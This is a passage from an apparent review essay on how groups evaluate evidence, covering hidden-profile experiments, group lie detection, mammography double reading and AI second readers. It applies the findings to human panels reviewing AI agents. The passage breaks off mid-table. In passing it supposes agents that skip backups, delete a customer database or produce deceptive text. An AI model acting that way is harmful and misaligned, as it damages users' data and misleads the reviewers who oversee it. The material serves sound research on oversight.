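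That pattern makes the correlations with performance harder to interpret. If a team shares more information when several members already know the answer, its good decision may result as much from those members' knowledge as from the sharing.

A later meta-analysis of 20 publications also found a bias towards common facts, but a smaller one than its authors expected. The bias was weaker when groups had few options to choose from and less than 30 minutes to talk. The result on options is mildly encouraging for reviewers, who often have only two, accept or reject. The result on time seems to conflict with the usual advice to hold longer meetings. *Shared Information Bias*, a University of Kansas textbook chapter, gives this advice because groups tend to start with common facts and reach unique ones later.

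### Why groups miss the answer

Groups talk more about common facts partly because of simple probability. Suppose each of four members has a one-in-three chance of mentioning any fact they know. A unique fact, known to only one member, then comes up a third of the time, while a common fact, known to all four, comes up 80% of the time (1 − (2/3)⁴). Discussion can therefore favor common facts even if no member is biased. In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), three-person groups had to work out which of two professors was the nominee for a teaching award. The groups talked more about common facts, but only the amount of unique information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

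*Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles* (Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues, 2010) tested whether groups choose wrongly only because members don't share facts that they alone hold. If so, people who received every fact would choose correctly. Students working alone chose among three applicants for a professorship. They received 45 facts, either on one complete list or on three overlapping partial lists, each of which favoured the wrong applicant.

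| Who decided, and how the facts arrived | Right choices |
|---|---|
| One person, complete list | 87% |
| One person, three partial lists together | 78% |
| One person, one partial list, then a stated preference, then the other two lists | 25% |
| Three people, one partial list each, then discussion | 7% |
| Three people, complete list each, then discussion | 100% |

People who received the three partial lists together did three times as well as people who received the same lists but had to state a preference after the first. Faulmüller and colleagues suggest that people examine a fact more critically when it contradicts their view, and so find more wrong with it. They estimate that almost half of groups would fail for this reason alone, even if members shared every fact and coordinated perfectly. If each member of a group of three has a 25% chance of seeing the answer, and the group needs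 only one member to see it, the group fails 42% of the time, which roughly matches their estimate.

The samples were small, with 15 to 18 people or groups in most rows and only five groups in the last. The difference between 25% and 7% could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish how much harm the discussion added. The difference between 78% and 25% is much less likely to be due to chance.

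Each partial list had 27 facts, so the members of a three-person group read 81 between them and then spent time talking. A single person who read the complete list of 45 did far better with less total work. If one reviewer can read an agent's whole record, dividing it among three is a poor use of their time. Dividing the record makes sense when it is too long for anyone to read in full.

A rival account, social validation, holds that common facts carry extra weight because other members can confirm them. Eli and Farah can confirm Dana's statement that the tests pass, but not what she alone saw in the log. Faulmüller and colleagues separated this effect from early preferences in another experiment. Participants read the transcript of an invented discussion that contained every fact and favoured A overall, although the facts that other speakers confirmed favoured B.

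Some participants had started with facts that favoured B and others with facts that favoured C, and in both cases 58% kept their original choice. Only 19% of those who started with C switched to B, the applicant with the socially confirmed support. People can evidently keep an early preference without anyone confirming it. Social validation may still matter, since other experiments have found that people judge a fact more accurate and relevant after somebody else confirms it.

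Members may also have motives for withholding facts. Sharing a fact that contradicts the group can lose a member some goodwill, and Nicholson and colleagues describe experiments in which people rated partners more highly when those partners shared facts that supported the rater's own preference. In another experiment they describe, groups that could win money for solving the task did better than groups that could only avoid losing money. However, making groups more accountable to an outside audience improved neither their exchange of information nor their decisions.

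Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2009), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, tested whether members simply wanted different things. They repeated the election but paid every member $1 for each positive characteristic of the candidate their group chose, minus 50 cents for each negative one, so all members had the same reason to find the best candidate. Only 2 of 18 groups chose that candidate, fewer than would be expected from guessing.

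When groups could bring their information sheets to the discussion, all 12 chose correctly, compared with 2 of 18 when they could not. The rounds with sheets always came last, so practice may explain some of the improvement, but the difference seems too large for practice alone to explain.

The explanation that Lightle and colleagues favour is memory, and their payments make it possible to calculate its effect. Let p be the chance that a member remembers a given fact. In a group of four, at least one member remembers a common fact with probability c = 1 − (1 − p)⁴. The best candidate, A, had eight positive facts, all unique, and four negative ones, all common. B had four positive facts, all common, and four negative ones, all unique. If members report everything they remember, the candidates' expected values in dollars are:

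A = 8p − 2c

B = 4c − 2p

If members remembered every fact they were given, their pooled information would make A worth $6 and B worth $2. They remembered only about 33% of their facts, so a fact given to all four members had about an 80% chance of being remembered by at least one of them. At those rates, the pooled information makes A look worth about $1.05 and B about $2.54, so even honest and unbiased members would choose B. A would look better only if members remembered more than 58% of their facts.

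Lightle and colleagues then cut the number of facts each member had to remember from 30 to 12. Members recalled 85% of them correctly. At that rate, the model predicted that groups would succeed in 78% of decisions, but they succeeded in only 35%. Groups filled in checklists as they talked, and 93% chose the candidate who scored best, or tied for best, on their own checklist, so careless reasoning did not explain the shortfall.

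Many of the checklists contained errors because members had misremembered about 13% of their facts, for instance by recalling a negative rating as positive. Groups corrected 88% of the mistakes about common facts, but nobody else could catch a mistake about a unique fact. Since the common facts favoured the wrong candidate, these corrections pushed groups towards the wrong choice. Lightle and colleagues estimate that groups would have succeeded about 67% of the time if they had corrected mistakes about unique facts at the same rate. They also suggest that correcting mistakes may be why groups spend so long on common facts.

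An important difference between the tasks may reconcile the memory account with the results of Faulmüller and colleagues, whose participants could study all three lists for as long as they liked and still mostly chose wrongly. Lightle and colleagues gave every fact a numerical value, so a group that could see its sheets only had to add up the values. Faulmüller's students, who were choosing a professor, had to decide for themselves how much each fact mattered, so an early preference could influence them. Reviewing an AI agent's work is usually more like choosing the professor. Keeping the log open during the discussion should prevent failures of memory, but reviewers will still have to judge how much a skipped backup matters.

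### Disagreement before the discussion

Stasser and Titus expected that groups would find A more often if half the members started with facts favouring B and half with facts favouring C. This split didn't help, and only 12% of those groups chose A. However, they controlled only what members read, and members' preferences did not divide as neatly as planned.

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, first asked people for their preferences, then used the answers to assemble groups. Their 135 three-person groups chose an airline pilot from four candidates. When all three members preferred the same wrong candidate, 7% of groups chose the right one. When members disagreed but were all wrong, 26% did. When members disagreed and one of them preferred the right candidate, 62% did. All 19 groups with full information chose the right candidate.

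The 62% success rate is less surprising than the 26%, because any group benefits from having a member who is already right. In the groups with 26% success, members disagreed only about which wrong candidate to choose, yet they still did better than the groups that agreed. Groups with any disagreement talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for the others, and mentioned 71% of the available facts instead of 54%. One group without disagreement mentioned no facts, because its members stopped once they found that their preferences matched.

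When a panel votes, a lone objection is often weak evidence of a flaw because false alarms are common. In a discussion, the objection can be useful even if it is mistaken, because answering it brings out facts that only one member would otherwise have known.

### Roles and structured discussion

Assigned disagreement has improved group decisions less reliably than genuine disagreement. Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Information sampling and group decision making*, made each member the advocate of one candidate. The groups exchanged more facts, but according to Nicholson and colleagues their decisions were no better. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, did find better decisions in groups that used a devil's advocate, a member assigned to argue against the favoured option. Those groups also had more personal friction, and the researchers warn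 that the benefit may shrink when the misleading facts are stronger.

When a group uses expert roles, everyone learns which member knows about which part of the problem. Nicholson and colleagues list this among the few measures that have improved both the exchange of information and the decision, citing a 1995 experiment by Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum. The donor-records reviewers could easily do this. If Dana and Farah both know that only Farah has read the end of the log, Dana can ask her how it ended, and Farah knows that nobody else will report it.

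Groups seem to share more information when their discussions are structured, for example by instructions to share everything before deciding or by formats that make every member contribute. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found a correlation of 0.41 between structure and sharing. The evidence that structure improves decisions is more mixed. Requiring groups to rank all the options improved both sharing and decisions in one experiment that Nicholson and colleagues cite, while training members to be vigilant about information improved only sharing. Nicholson and colleagues' own method, in which groups imagine that their decision has failed and explain why, improved both sharing and decisions in a hiring task.

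Voigtlaender, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2009), in *Listing and Structuring of Discussion Content*, found that individuals were also more likely to identify both the best and the worst option when they listed and organised all the information about each one. Reviewers could do something equivalent by filling in a shared table of findings before anyone argues for a verdict.

### Delaying the verdict

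The simplest remedy is to exchange facts before opinions. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010), whose results Nicholson and colleagues summarise, told some participants what the other members of an invented group preferred. Only 28% of them solved the hidden profile, compared with 61% of those who heard nothing about preferences. Hearing the preferences lowered performance even when one of them was correct. Among real groups, 40% succeeded when members discussed the candidates' attributes first, and 7% when they began with preferences. Mojzisch told the British Psychological Society's *Digest* that 90% of group discussions start with members exchanging preferences, and that learning these preferences at the start makes group decisions worse. The *Digest* attributes this to members paying less attention to the relevant facts.

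This advice is compatible with the finding that disagreement helps, because members who disagree will bring up different facts even if they keep their verdicts to themselves for the first ten minutes. Delay stops members from influencing each other with their verdicts, but each may already have formed a private one from partial evidence. The results of Faulmüller and colleagues suggest that these private verdicts cause much of the harm to group decisions.

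When a panel votes, collecting each verdict before anyone talks keeps one member's mistake from spreading, which is sensible if all members have seen the same evidence. But if each has seen a different part, an early verdict is based on only a fraction of the evidence, and giving it makes the member's opinion harder to change. These reviewers would probably do better to circulate written findings first and give separate verdicts after everyone has read them.

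### From students to reviewers of AI outputs

Most of these experiments used students who were choosing job or election candidates, but experienced decision-makers have also done badly. *Quality of group decisions by board members* (Coffeng, van Steenbergen and colleagues, 2021) tested 141 board members of Dutch non-profit organisations, who worked in groups of three to choose a manager from three candidates. Only a fifth of the 47 groups chose the best candidate, which is worse than picking at random, and the majority's initial preference strongly influenced the result.

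Twenty-three of the groups used a discussion procedure, either assigned advocates or a written list of pros and cons, and 24 used none. Members of the groups with a procedure felt more strongly that they had weighed both sides, but their decisions were no better. With so few groups, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Still, it gives no reason to think that seniority protects a panel, and it suggests that how thorough a review process feels to the people in it may be a poor guide to its quality.

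How well group members know each other may matter more than their seniority. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups a case with several suspects. When all members had the same clues, groups of strangers were most likely to identify the culprit. When members held different clues, groups that included people who knew each other did best, because they pooled information while strangers tended to add up opinions. A review team that works together every week may therefore do better than strangers in a laboratory.

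These experiments differ from real review panels more in their tasks than in their participants. Researchers design hidden-profile tasks so that members' first impressions mislead them, and nobody knows how often the record of an AI agent's work has that structure. When partial evidence points to the right answer, an early preference does no harm. We therefore can't use the failure rates in these experiments to estimate how often real review panels fail.

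The experiments also leave out decisive facts. Stasser and Titus avoided extremely undesirable attributes because they would have made the profiles unrealistic, and Schulz-Hardt and colleagues did the same. If a reviewer discovers that an agent deleted the customer database, mentioning that one fact should be enough to decide the verdict. The laboratory results therefore apply best to flaws that show up only as several minor oddities in different places.

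Many flaws in AI outputs are also easier to prove than the merits of a job candidate. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found that teams shared more information when a task had a demonstrably correct answer. The bias towards facts that every member already had was also smaller on these tasks, at 0.62 compared with 0.86 on matters of judgment. Reviewers can often run the program again or reopen the log, which the students could not do. These differences should make code review easier than choosing a student president, but they help much less with questions such as whether advice is balanced. The human results also give little direct evidence about AI judges, which researchers have tested separately on hidden profiles.

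Lightle and colleagues conclude from the errors nobody could correct that groups should duplicate some of the work. If two reviewers read each part of a log, each can catch what the other misremembers, and either might mention a finding that the other leaves out. The team must then cover less of the record or do more reading. Overlap protects against honest mistakes by the reviewers but does less when the record itself is misleading, which is closer to the situation in experiments where groups try to detect lies.

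## Experiments on groups trying to detect lies

In most lie-detection experiments, the whole group sees the same evidence, and the person who supplied it may be trying to mislead them. In 2015 Nadav Klein and Nicholas Epley of the University of Chicago reported that groups who talked before giving a verdict caught more lies than people judging alone, though only by a few percentage points. Combining the separate verdicts of people who hadn't talked produced no gain, so pooling verdicts alone doesn't explain the improvement. Some other researchers have found no gain from discussion.

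### How well people do alone

People are bad at spotting lies. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 24,483 people who had tried to distinguish lies from truths without special aids or training. On average they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies. Psychologists call this tendency to believe what one hears the truth bias.

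Experience doesn't seem to help much. Science News' *Lie defectives* describes an analysis in which Bond and DePaulo found no advantage for experienced judges. Dunbar, Burgoon and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting ulterior motives from verbal cues in group deliberations*, cite a study of audit interviews in which neither new nor experienced auditors beat chance. Scientific American's *Lie Detection Is a Team Sport* reports higher accuracy, about 65%, for people with training. All these results concern professionals working alone, so they don't show how much a team of investigators would gain from talking to each other.

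Voting helps very little when accuracy is this low. If three people each recognise 61% of truths and 47% of lies, and their errors are independent, a majority recognises 66.2% of truths and 45.5% of lies. The majority therefore has a stronger truth bias than one person and catches slightly fewer lies. Under the unanimity rule, where a statement is accepted only if all three believe it, they would catch 85% of lies but also reject 77% of truths.

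### Klein and Epley's experiments

Klein and Epley ran four experiments, each with 180 to 360 people, according to Quartz's *Research shows how you can tell if someone is lying*. In the first two, individuals or three-person groups watched ten videos of people making statements and decided whether each statement was true. The lies were low-stakes white lies. The third experiment used clips from *Golden Balls*, a British game show with prizes of up to about £100,000. Contestants try to convince a partner that they will split the money, though they may plan to take it all.

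In the largest gap Scientific American reports, groups were 62% accurate and individuals 54%. According to a second Scientific American report, groups recognised truths about as well as individuals did but were up to 8.5 percentage points better at recognising lies, and groups of six did no better than groups of three. On the game show, where people lied for real money, the groups' advantage was only about four percentage points, according to ScienceAlert.

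A group that had only become more suspicious would also catch more lies, but it would wrongly doubt more truths. The table shows the difference, starting from the typical individual rates and assuming that half the statements are lies. The last column gives sensitivity, or d′, a standard measure of how well someone can tell two things apart. Researchers calculate it by converting the detection rate and the false-alarm rate into z-scores (positions on a normal curve, in standard deviations) and subtracting the second from the first.

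| Evaluator | Lies caught | Truths doubted | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical individual | 47% | 39% | 54% | 0.20 |
| More suspicious, no more discerning | 55% | 47% | 54% | 0.20 |
| More discerning about lies | 55% | 39% | 58% | 0.40 |

Klein and Epley's groups resembled the last row, because they caught more lies without doubting more truths. Suspicion alone can't produce that result.

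### Why talking helped

Klein and Epley tested whether groups did better merely by pooling their members' opinions, as a vote does, by combining the verdicts of people who had judged separately. According to Pacific Standard's *Lie Detection Takes a Village*, these "nominal" groups were right 54% of the time, no better than individuals. Even if their errors were fully independent, three people who are each right 54% of the time would reach only 56% by majority vote, compared with 62% for the groups that talked.

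There may be nobody in a group who is especially good at spotting lies, which weakens another possible explanation, that discussion reveals such a person and the others defer to them. Science News reports that individual scores cluster near the average, and that the highest, about 75%, was no higher than the top score expected if everyone had guessed. If three people guess on ten clips, they average five correct answers each, but the top scorer of the three averages 6.3. A group that scores 62% therefore may not beat its best member's score, even if that member was only lucky, though nobody could identify that member beforehand.

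In the fourth experiment, Klein and Epley tested this explanation against a third, that discussion brings out observations that no member would have used alone, according to Medical Xpress' *New study finds group discussion improves lie detection* (2015). They varied whether members judged the clips individually before or after the group discussed them. They concluded that groups did more than make the most of the little accuracy their members already had, according to a summary reprinted in Bownds' *Groups are better lie detectors than individuals* (2015).

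ScienceAlert also describes an unpublished follow-up by Klein in which groups didn't have to agree on a verdict. Discussion still helped, so the benefit can't depend on reaching consensus.

This is decent evidence against the first two explanations, but it supports the third mainly by elimination. People who expect to discuss a clip might also watch it more carefully or think about it longer. To show that new observations cause the gain, researchers would have to check the conversations for cases where groups corrected themselves after someone pointed out something the others had missed. Epley told Scientific American that the effects are small and variable, and that what gives groups this "nudge" is still an open question.

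### Where the effect appears and where it doesn't

*Structured groups make more accurate veracity judgements than individuals* (Hamlin, Bolger and colleagues, 2021) reviews several other experiments, which have given mixed results. In 2004 Frank and colleagues had already found the same pattern as Klein and Epley: groups were better than individuals at judging lies but no different at judging truths. In 2015 McHaney and colleagues found that groups whose members had worked together before beat individuals on both truths and lies. That fits the earlier finding that people who know each other are more willing to pool what they know. But Culhane and colleagues found no advantage for pairs.

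In an experiment with 129 people, Park, Levine and colleagues (2002) found no advantage for groups either (*Group and individual accuracy in deception detection*). Hamlin and colleagues point out that the experiment used only two speakers, so the result may be peculiar to those two. The groups were also more confident than individuals, despite being no more accurate. If the same is true of review panels, a panel's confidence is a poor reason to skip further checks.

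In their own experiment, Hamlin and colleagues used written advice instead of conversation. They gave 250 people 16 short accounts of a holiday, half of them invented. Participants judged whether each account was true and explained their reasons. Most then read the verdicts and reasons of 1, 5, 9 or 13 earlier readers before judging again, while a control group read a short summary of the account instead.

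Accuracy across all conditions rose from 64.6% to 66.6%. The number of verdicts people read made no significant difference. Improvement also didn't differ significantly between the control group and people who read one other verdict, though the difference was close to significant (p = 0.051). Some of the gain may therefore have come from having a second chance to judge.

Surprisingly, seeing 13 verdicts helped participants no more than seeing one. The researchers had chosen accounts that about 60% of readers judged correctly, since people usually judge written statements no better than chance. If 13 readers each have an independent 60% chance of being right, their majority is right 77% of the time, so participants could have gained a lot by following the majority. Perhaps they mostly trusted their own first judgment, or perhaps the earlier readers made the same mistakes more often than the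 selection of accounts would suggest.

Live discussion of written material has done somewhat better. Carbone, Marcatto and Ferrante (2026), in *Thinking together*, asked 111 students to rate four news stories, two real and two fake. The students then reconsidered two of the stories alone, by writing down their reasons, and discussed the other two for up to six minutes in online groups of three. On a six-point scale where higher means a more accurate judgment, ratings of fake stories rose from 3.84 to 4.35 after discussion. After solitary writing, they rose from 3.88 to 4.08, which was not significant.

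This makes it less likely that extra thought alone explains the benefit of discussion, although three people talking still use more time in total than one person writing. Greater suspicion is harder to rule out as an explanation. Across both tasks, accuracy on the real stories fell from 3.30 to 3.15, which was not statistically significant but is in the direction one would expect if students had become more doubtful of everything. Students who had taken part in the discussions also improved on the next fake story they considered alone, but four stories are too few to show whether they had learned to reason better or simply to doubt more.

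### Why discussion helps here but fails in hidden profiles

In the hidden-profile experiments, groups often missed the right answer even though their members held all the facts between them. Lie-detection groups differ in that all the members watch the same recording. Suppose three people see a contestant promise to split the money, and one remarks that he avoided a direct question. The other two heard the same exchange, so they can judge whether she is right. In the earlier donor-records example, by contrast, when Dana reports that the agent skipped a backup, Eli and Farah have read other parts of the log and can only take her word for it.

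Faulmüller and colleagues' experiment gives this explanation some support, because groups did far better on the same task when every member had the complete list of facts. But each partial list also favoured the wrong applicant, so the experiment can't separate the effect of holding different facts from the effect of starting with the wrong preference.

When groups judge whether someone is lying, their members seldom all start with the wrong answer. If three people are each right 54% of the time and err independently, they will disagree on about three-quarters of the clips. Whenever they disagree, at least one of them must be right, because they can only answer "true" or "lie". In a hidden-profile group choosing among three or four candidates, members can disagree and all be wrong. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' groups did best when members disagreed and one of them already preferred the right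 candidate. Klein and Epley's groups may have gained because they often started with a disagreement in which someone was right, whether or not members had seen the same recording.

One way to distinguish these explanations is to look at cases where a liar convinces all three viewers. If groups do better because they share evidence, one viewer may still mention an odd detail that the others can recognise. If they do better because they disagree, discussion will probably just confirm the mistake. Carbone and colleagues found that discussion improved accuracy even in groups with inaccurate members, which supports the shared-evidence explanation but is far from decisive.

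Dunbar and colleagues combined a hidden profile with lying. They ran 22 mock hiring committees of four or five people and secretly told two members of each to push for a weak candidate. Everyone read the candidates' résumés, but each member also read notes from one candidate's interview that no one else saw, and reported them to the rest. The "spies" were free to embellish. Other members rated the spies as less trustworthy than the honest members but still had difficulty detecting them. The spies also tended to repeat opinions that others had already expressed.

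That is what we should expect if discussion works badly when nobody can check a member's claims. But these liars took part in the discussion, unlike the speakers in Klein and Epley's videos, and there were no comparison groups in which everyone had read all the notes. The shared recording is therefore still only a plausible explanation. A better test would show some groups a whole recording and show each member of other groups a different third of it. It would also compare clips that divide viewers with clips that fool nearly all of them.

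### Lies without a face or voice

Evaluators reading deceptive text from an AI model can't see facial expressions or hear a tone of voice, but this may not make them much less accurate. In the experiments reported in *Does Biasing Nonverbal Information Deteriorate*, people judged more accurately when they followed a simple rule than when they used whatever cues they liked. Misleading nonverbal behaviour could reduce their accuracy even when they followed the rule. The researchers conclude that people wrongly assume that seeing a speaker's behaviour helps them detect lies.

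Text may suit discussion better than video. A reviewer can quote the sentence that seems wrong, and the others can reread it instead of relying on memory. This advantage disappears if the record is so long that the reviewers divide it between them, because they are then in the same position as Dana, Eli and Farah. When the evidence of deception is outside the text, discussing an agent's report can't replace opening the files.

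The cues themselves may transfer less well to AI-written text. Someone who invents a holiday has to make up every museum and restaurant, so a vague account is some reason for doubt. A language model can produce convincing detail whether or not any of it is true. People told the lies in both Klein and Epley's experiments and Hamlin and colleagues' holiday accounts, so the gains measured there needn't apply to lies written by AI. *Lying in Groups*, a registered plan for an experiment, would at least remove the face and voice by having participants read transcripts, alone or in groups of similar or dissimilar people, and try to identify which speaker is the real John or Jane Doe.

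Even if the whole benefit carried over, it would be small in absolute terms wherever deception is rare. Among 1,000 statements that include ten lies, a typical individual catches about five lies and wrongly doubts about 386 of the 990 truths. A group that is eight percentage points better at detecting lies catches roughly one more, doubts just as many truths, and takes at least three times as many person-hours. Discussion makes more sense for outputs already flagged by a check that takes less work, since a larger share of those should be deceptive.

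## Second readers in medicine, and two-person checks required by law

The experiments described so far lasted about an hour and mostly involved students. Breast screening offers a much longer record of second evaluators in ordinary work. Many European programmes have two trained people examine every woman's scans, store both verdicts and later learn which women had cancer. One English dataset covers more than a million women. Screening finds cancer in fewer than 1% of women and a missed case can be fatal, conditions a laboratory can't easily imitate.

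### How double reading works

In double reading, two readers separately examine a woman's mammograms (X-ray images of the breasts), and each decides whether to recall her for further tests. Programmes differ in how they settle disagreements. In England, a third reader or a small group decides, a step known as arbitration. In Norway, the two readers discuss every case that either flagged and consult a third if they can't agree. In one Dutch region, either reader's suspicion was enough for a recall.

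A missed cancer is a false accept, and an unnecessary recall is a false alarm. The Dutch arrangement is therefore the unanimity rule.

### What the second reader adds

In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018) followed 99,013 screenings under the Dutch arrangement. The first readers recalled 2,928 women and found 616 cancers. The second readers recalled another 612 women, 82 of whom had cancer. This raised detection by 13%, with about 6.5 extra false alarms for each extra cancer. That is far fewer than the 84 in the earlier example of three reviewers, largely because the Dutch readers seldom raise false alarms; the first readers wrongly recalled only about 2.3% of women.

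Arbitration between two readers can reduce both missed cancers and false alarms. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) analysed a year of records for 805,206 women in England. The first readers wanted to recall 4.76% of them, and at least one of the two readers wanted to recall 6.19%. After arbitration, the centres recalled only 4.08%. Yet the second reader alone had noticed 8.9% of the cancers they found. When only one reader wanted to recall a woman, her case was reviewed again instead of leading to an automatic recall. This added little work because the readers disagreed about only three or four women in every hundred.

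*Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, a Spanish study of 28,636 women, found 148 cancers with double reading and 137 with single reading, an increase of 8%, which is close to the English figure. The difference was not significant, and the study is sometimes taken as evidence against double reading, but it was probably too small to detect an increase of that size reliably.

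The extra cancers may matter less than their number suggests. In the English records, cancers found only by the second reader were smaller than the others, and more of them (30.5% versus 22.0%) were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread into surrounding tissue. Some cancers of this kind would never have caused harm, so finding them may only lead to unnecessary treatment.

A correct objection can also be dismissed during arbitration or consensus. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed 487,118 Norwegian women for two years. For 23% of the cancers found at screening, one of the two readers had judged the mammogram normal. Another 911 women had interval cancers, which are found between screening appointments. In 117 of these cases, a reader had flagged the mammogram,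 but the concern was dismissed at consensus.

About four in every 1,000 dismissed cases became interval cancers, compared with fewer than two in every 1,000 that both readers had initially cleared. A dismissed objection is therefore a weak warning sign. Recalling all 30,242 women whose cases the readers dismissed would have more than doubled the number of recalls and still missed most interval cancers, because both readers had initially cleared 81% of them. Martiniussen and colleagues cite reviews in which only 20–25% of interval cancers were visible on the earlier mammogram, so a third or fourth reader could not have found the rest.

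All these figures compare two readers with the first reader of a pair, rather than with a reader working alone. Coolen and colleagues point out that radiologists might read differently without a second reader as a safety net. If first readers take less care because a colleague will also look, these figures overstate what the second reader adds. A laboratory study can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to work alone or in pairs, but it usually has to include far more cancers than a real clinic would see, which may also change how people read.

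### Whether the second reader works independently

Some English breast screening centres hide the first reader's decision from the second, and others display it. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, used this difference to check whether second readers copy the first, using the records of 1,119,191 women. When the first reader had recalled a woman, the second disagreed in 38.6% of cases if the decision was hidden and 33.0% if it was visible. When the first reader had cleared her, seeing the decision made almost no difference to how often the second disagreed. Readers clear about 95% of women, so a colleague's decision to clear one gives the second reader little new information.

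Agreement between the two readers usually ends the process, so if the second reader copies the first reader's false alarm, the case doesn't reach the arbiter who might have dismissed it. Centres that hid the first reader's decision from the second recalled slightly fewer women after arbitration, 3.96% compared with 4.16%, and found about as many cancers.

However, hiding the decision may not have caused this difference. The first readers also recalled fewer women when their decisions were hidden from the second reader (5.09% compared with 5.35%), even though they had no earlier decision to influence them. The centres must have differed in other ways, so Cooper and colleagues looked separately at six centres that used both arrangements. Hiding the decision was still associated with lower odds of recall. That makes a real effect more likely, but the readers at those centres chose when to hide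 a decision, so the comparison wasn't randomised.

Seniority seems to affect copying too. In *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023) examined 83,265 screenings in north-east Scotland, where second readers don't see the first reader's opinion unless they choose to. Second readers agreed more often with first readers who were more experienced than they were, and less often with those who were less experienced. Of the ten readers who could be compared in both roles, four also agreed with the same partners at different rates depending on who read first, which is hard to explain if both readers always judge independently.

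De Vries and colleagues found no link between a pair's level of agreement and the number of cancers it detected. But they had only 11 readers, and some pairs had read little more than a hundred cases together, so the study could easily have missed a link. They also had no record of when second readers looked at the first reader's opinion.

### AI as a second reader

For years, researchers have considered replacing the second reader with software. In the British CADET II trial, one reader using an older kind of detection software found as many cancers as two readers but recalled 3.9% of women, compared with 3.4% for two readers, according to *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?*.

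Newer systems have done better. MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI support. The AI sent low- and intermediate-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and it also helped the radiologists interpret them, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with AI support found 29% more cancers than standard double reading, with 44% less reading work.

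The final results appeared in January 2026. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The plausible range ran from 35% fewer to 18% more with AI support, just inside the 20% increase the trial had set as its limit. The false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. Sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without. Finding harmless cancers also raises sensitivity, so this difference calls for some caution.

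This is strong evidence that a programme can drop most second readings if it adds a good AI system. It is weaker evidence about how much the second human reader contributed, because the AI both decided which scans needed two readers and assisted the remaining readers.

In a Spanish study of 31,301 women, AI cleared low-risk scans with no human reading, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women and recalls from 4.8% to 5.5%. That is about six extra false alarms per extra cancer, similar to the Dutch second readers, with 64% less work for radiologists. But the increase in recalls was too large to meet the study's standard for being no worse than double reading, according to the abstract reproduced in cancer.fr's *Dépistage, diagnostic,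 pronostic* (2026).

If AI replaces the second reader outright, people still have to settle its disagreements with the first. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* tested this on past scans from 50,000 women, with 22 readers arbitrating 8,732 cases. Screening with AI as the second reader was no worse than with two human readers, within a 5% margin. The arbiters corrected many of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled it on some women who later developed cancer. An AI evaluator that detects what people miss helps little if those people reject its findings because they can't see the reason for them.

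A team in Aberdeen kept both human readers and added AI as an extra check. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that the usual readers couldn't see the AI's results, so they couldn't copy them. If they cleared a woman whom the AI had flagged, two or three senior readers looked again at the areas it had marked. The evaluation found that AI could increase cancer detection by 10.4%, according to *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* (Times Higher Education, 2026), which the university sponsored. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a much larger British trial, with 700,000 women at 30 sites, is now testing whether AI can replace the second reader.

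### Pooling separate diagnoses

Clinics rarely ask more than three people about one scan, but researchers can calculate what larger groups would have decided. In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, Wolf and colleagues (2015) combined verdicts that radiologists had given separately on the same mammograms. Their rules included majority vote and a quorum, under which a set share of the group had to favour recalling the patient. The combined verdicts caught more cancers and raised fewer false alarms than individual radiologists did, and also outperformed the best radiologist in the group.

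The following year, some of the same researchers found that this result depends on how similar the doctors' accuracy is. Kurvers and colleagues (2016), in *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments*, used more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by over 140 doctors. Pooling beat the best doctor in a group when its members were about equally accurate, but did worse than that doctor when their accuracy differed too much.

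Voting theory predicts this for members of unequal ability. Suppose the best of three doctors is right 80% of the time and all three err independently. If the other two are equally accurate, a majority vote beats her judgment alone only when each of them is right more than two-thirds of the time. At 75%, they outvote her to correct a mistake in 11.3% of cases and to overturn a correct diagnosis in 5%. At 60%, they correct a mistake in 7.2% of cases and overturn a correct diagnosis in 12.8%.

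The condition is harder to meet when doctors tend to make the same mistakes, because two weaker doctors will then overturn a correct diagnosis more often. The condition is easier to apply in a clinic that tracks its readers' results than on a new panel whose members have no record.

### Synthetic committees and AI help

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and tutor?*, measured how much shared errors reduce the benefit of pooling judgments, and whether AI help changes this. They gave 336 medical trainees in China a lecture and a short workshop, then asked each to classify the same 30 chest scans, half of which showed cancer, as cancerous or benign. Some trainees had AI help in the workshop, some during the task, some in both and some in neither. The AI alone classified 25 of the 30 scans correctly.

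The trainees answered separately. Afterward, the researchers formed every possible group of three within each condition and took each group's majority answer. They then calculated how accurate the same groups would have been if their members' errors had been independent.

| AI help | Mean individual accuracy | Majority of three | Majority if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
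| In the workshop only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| During the task only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
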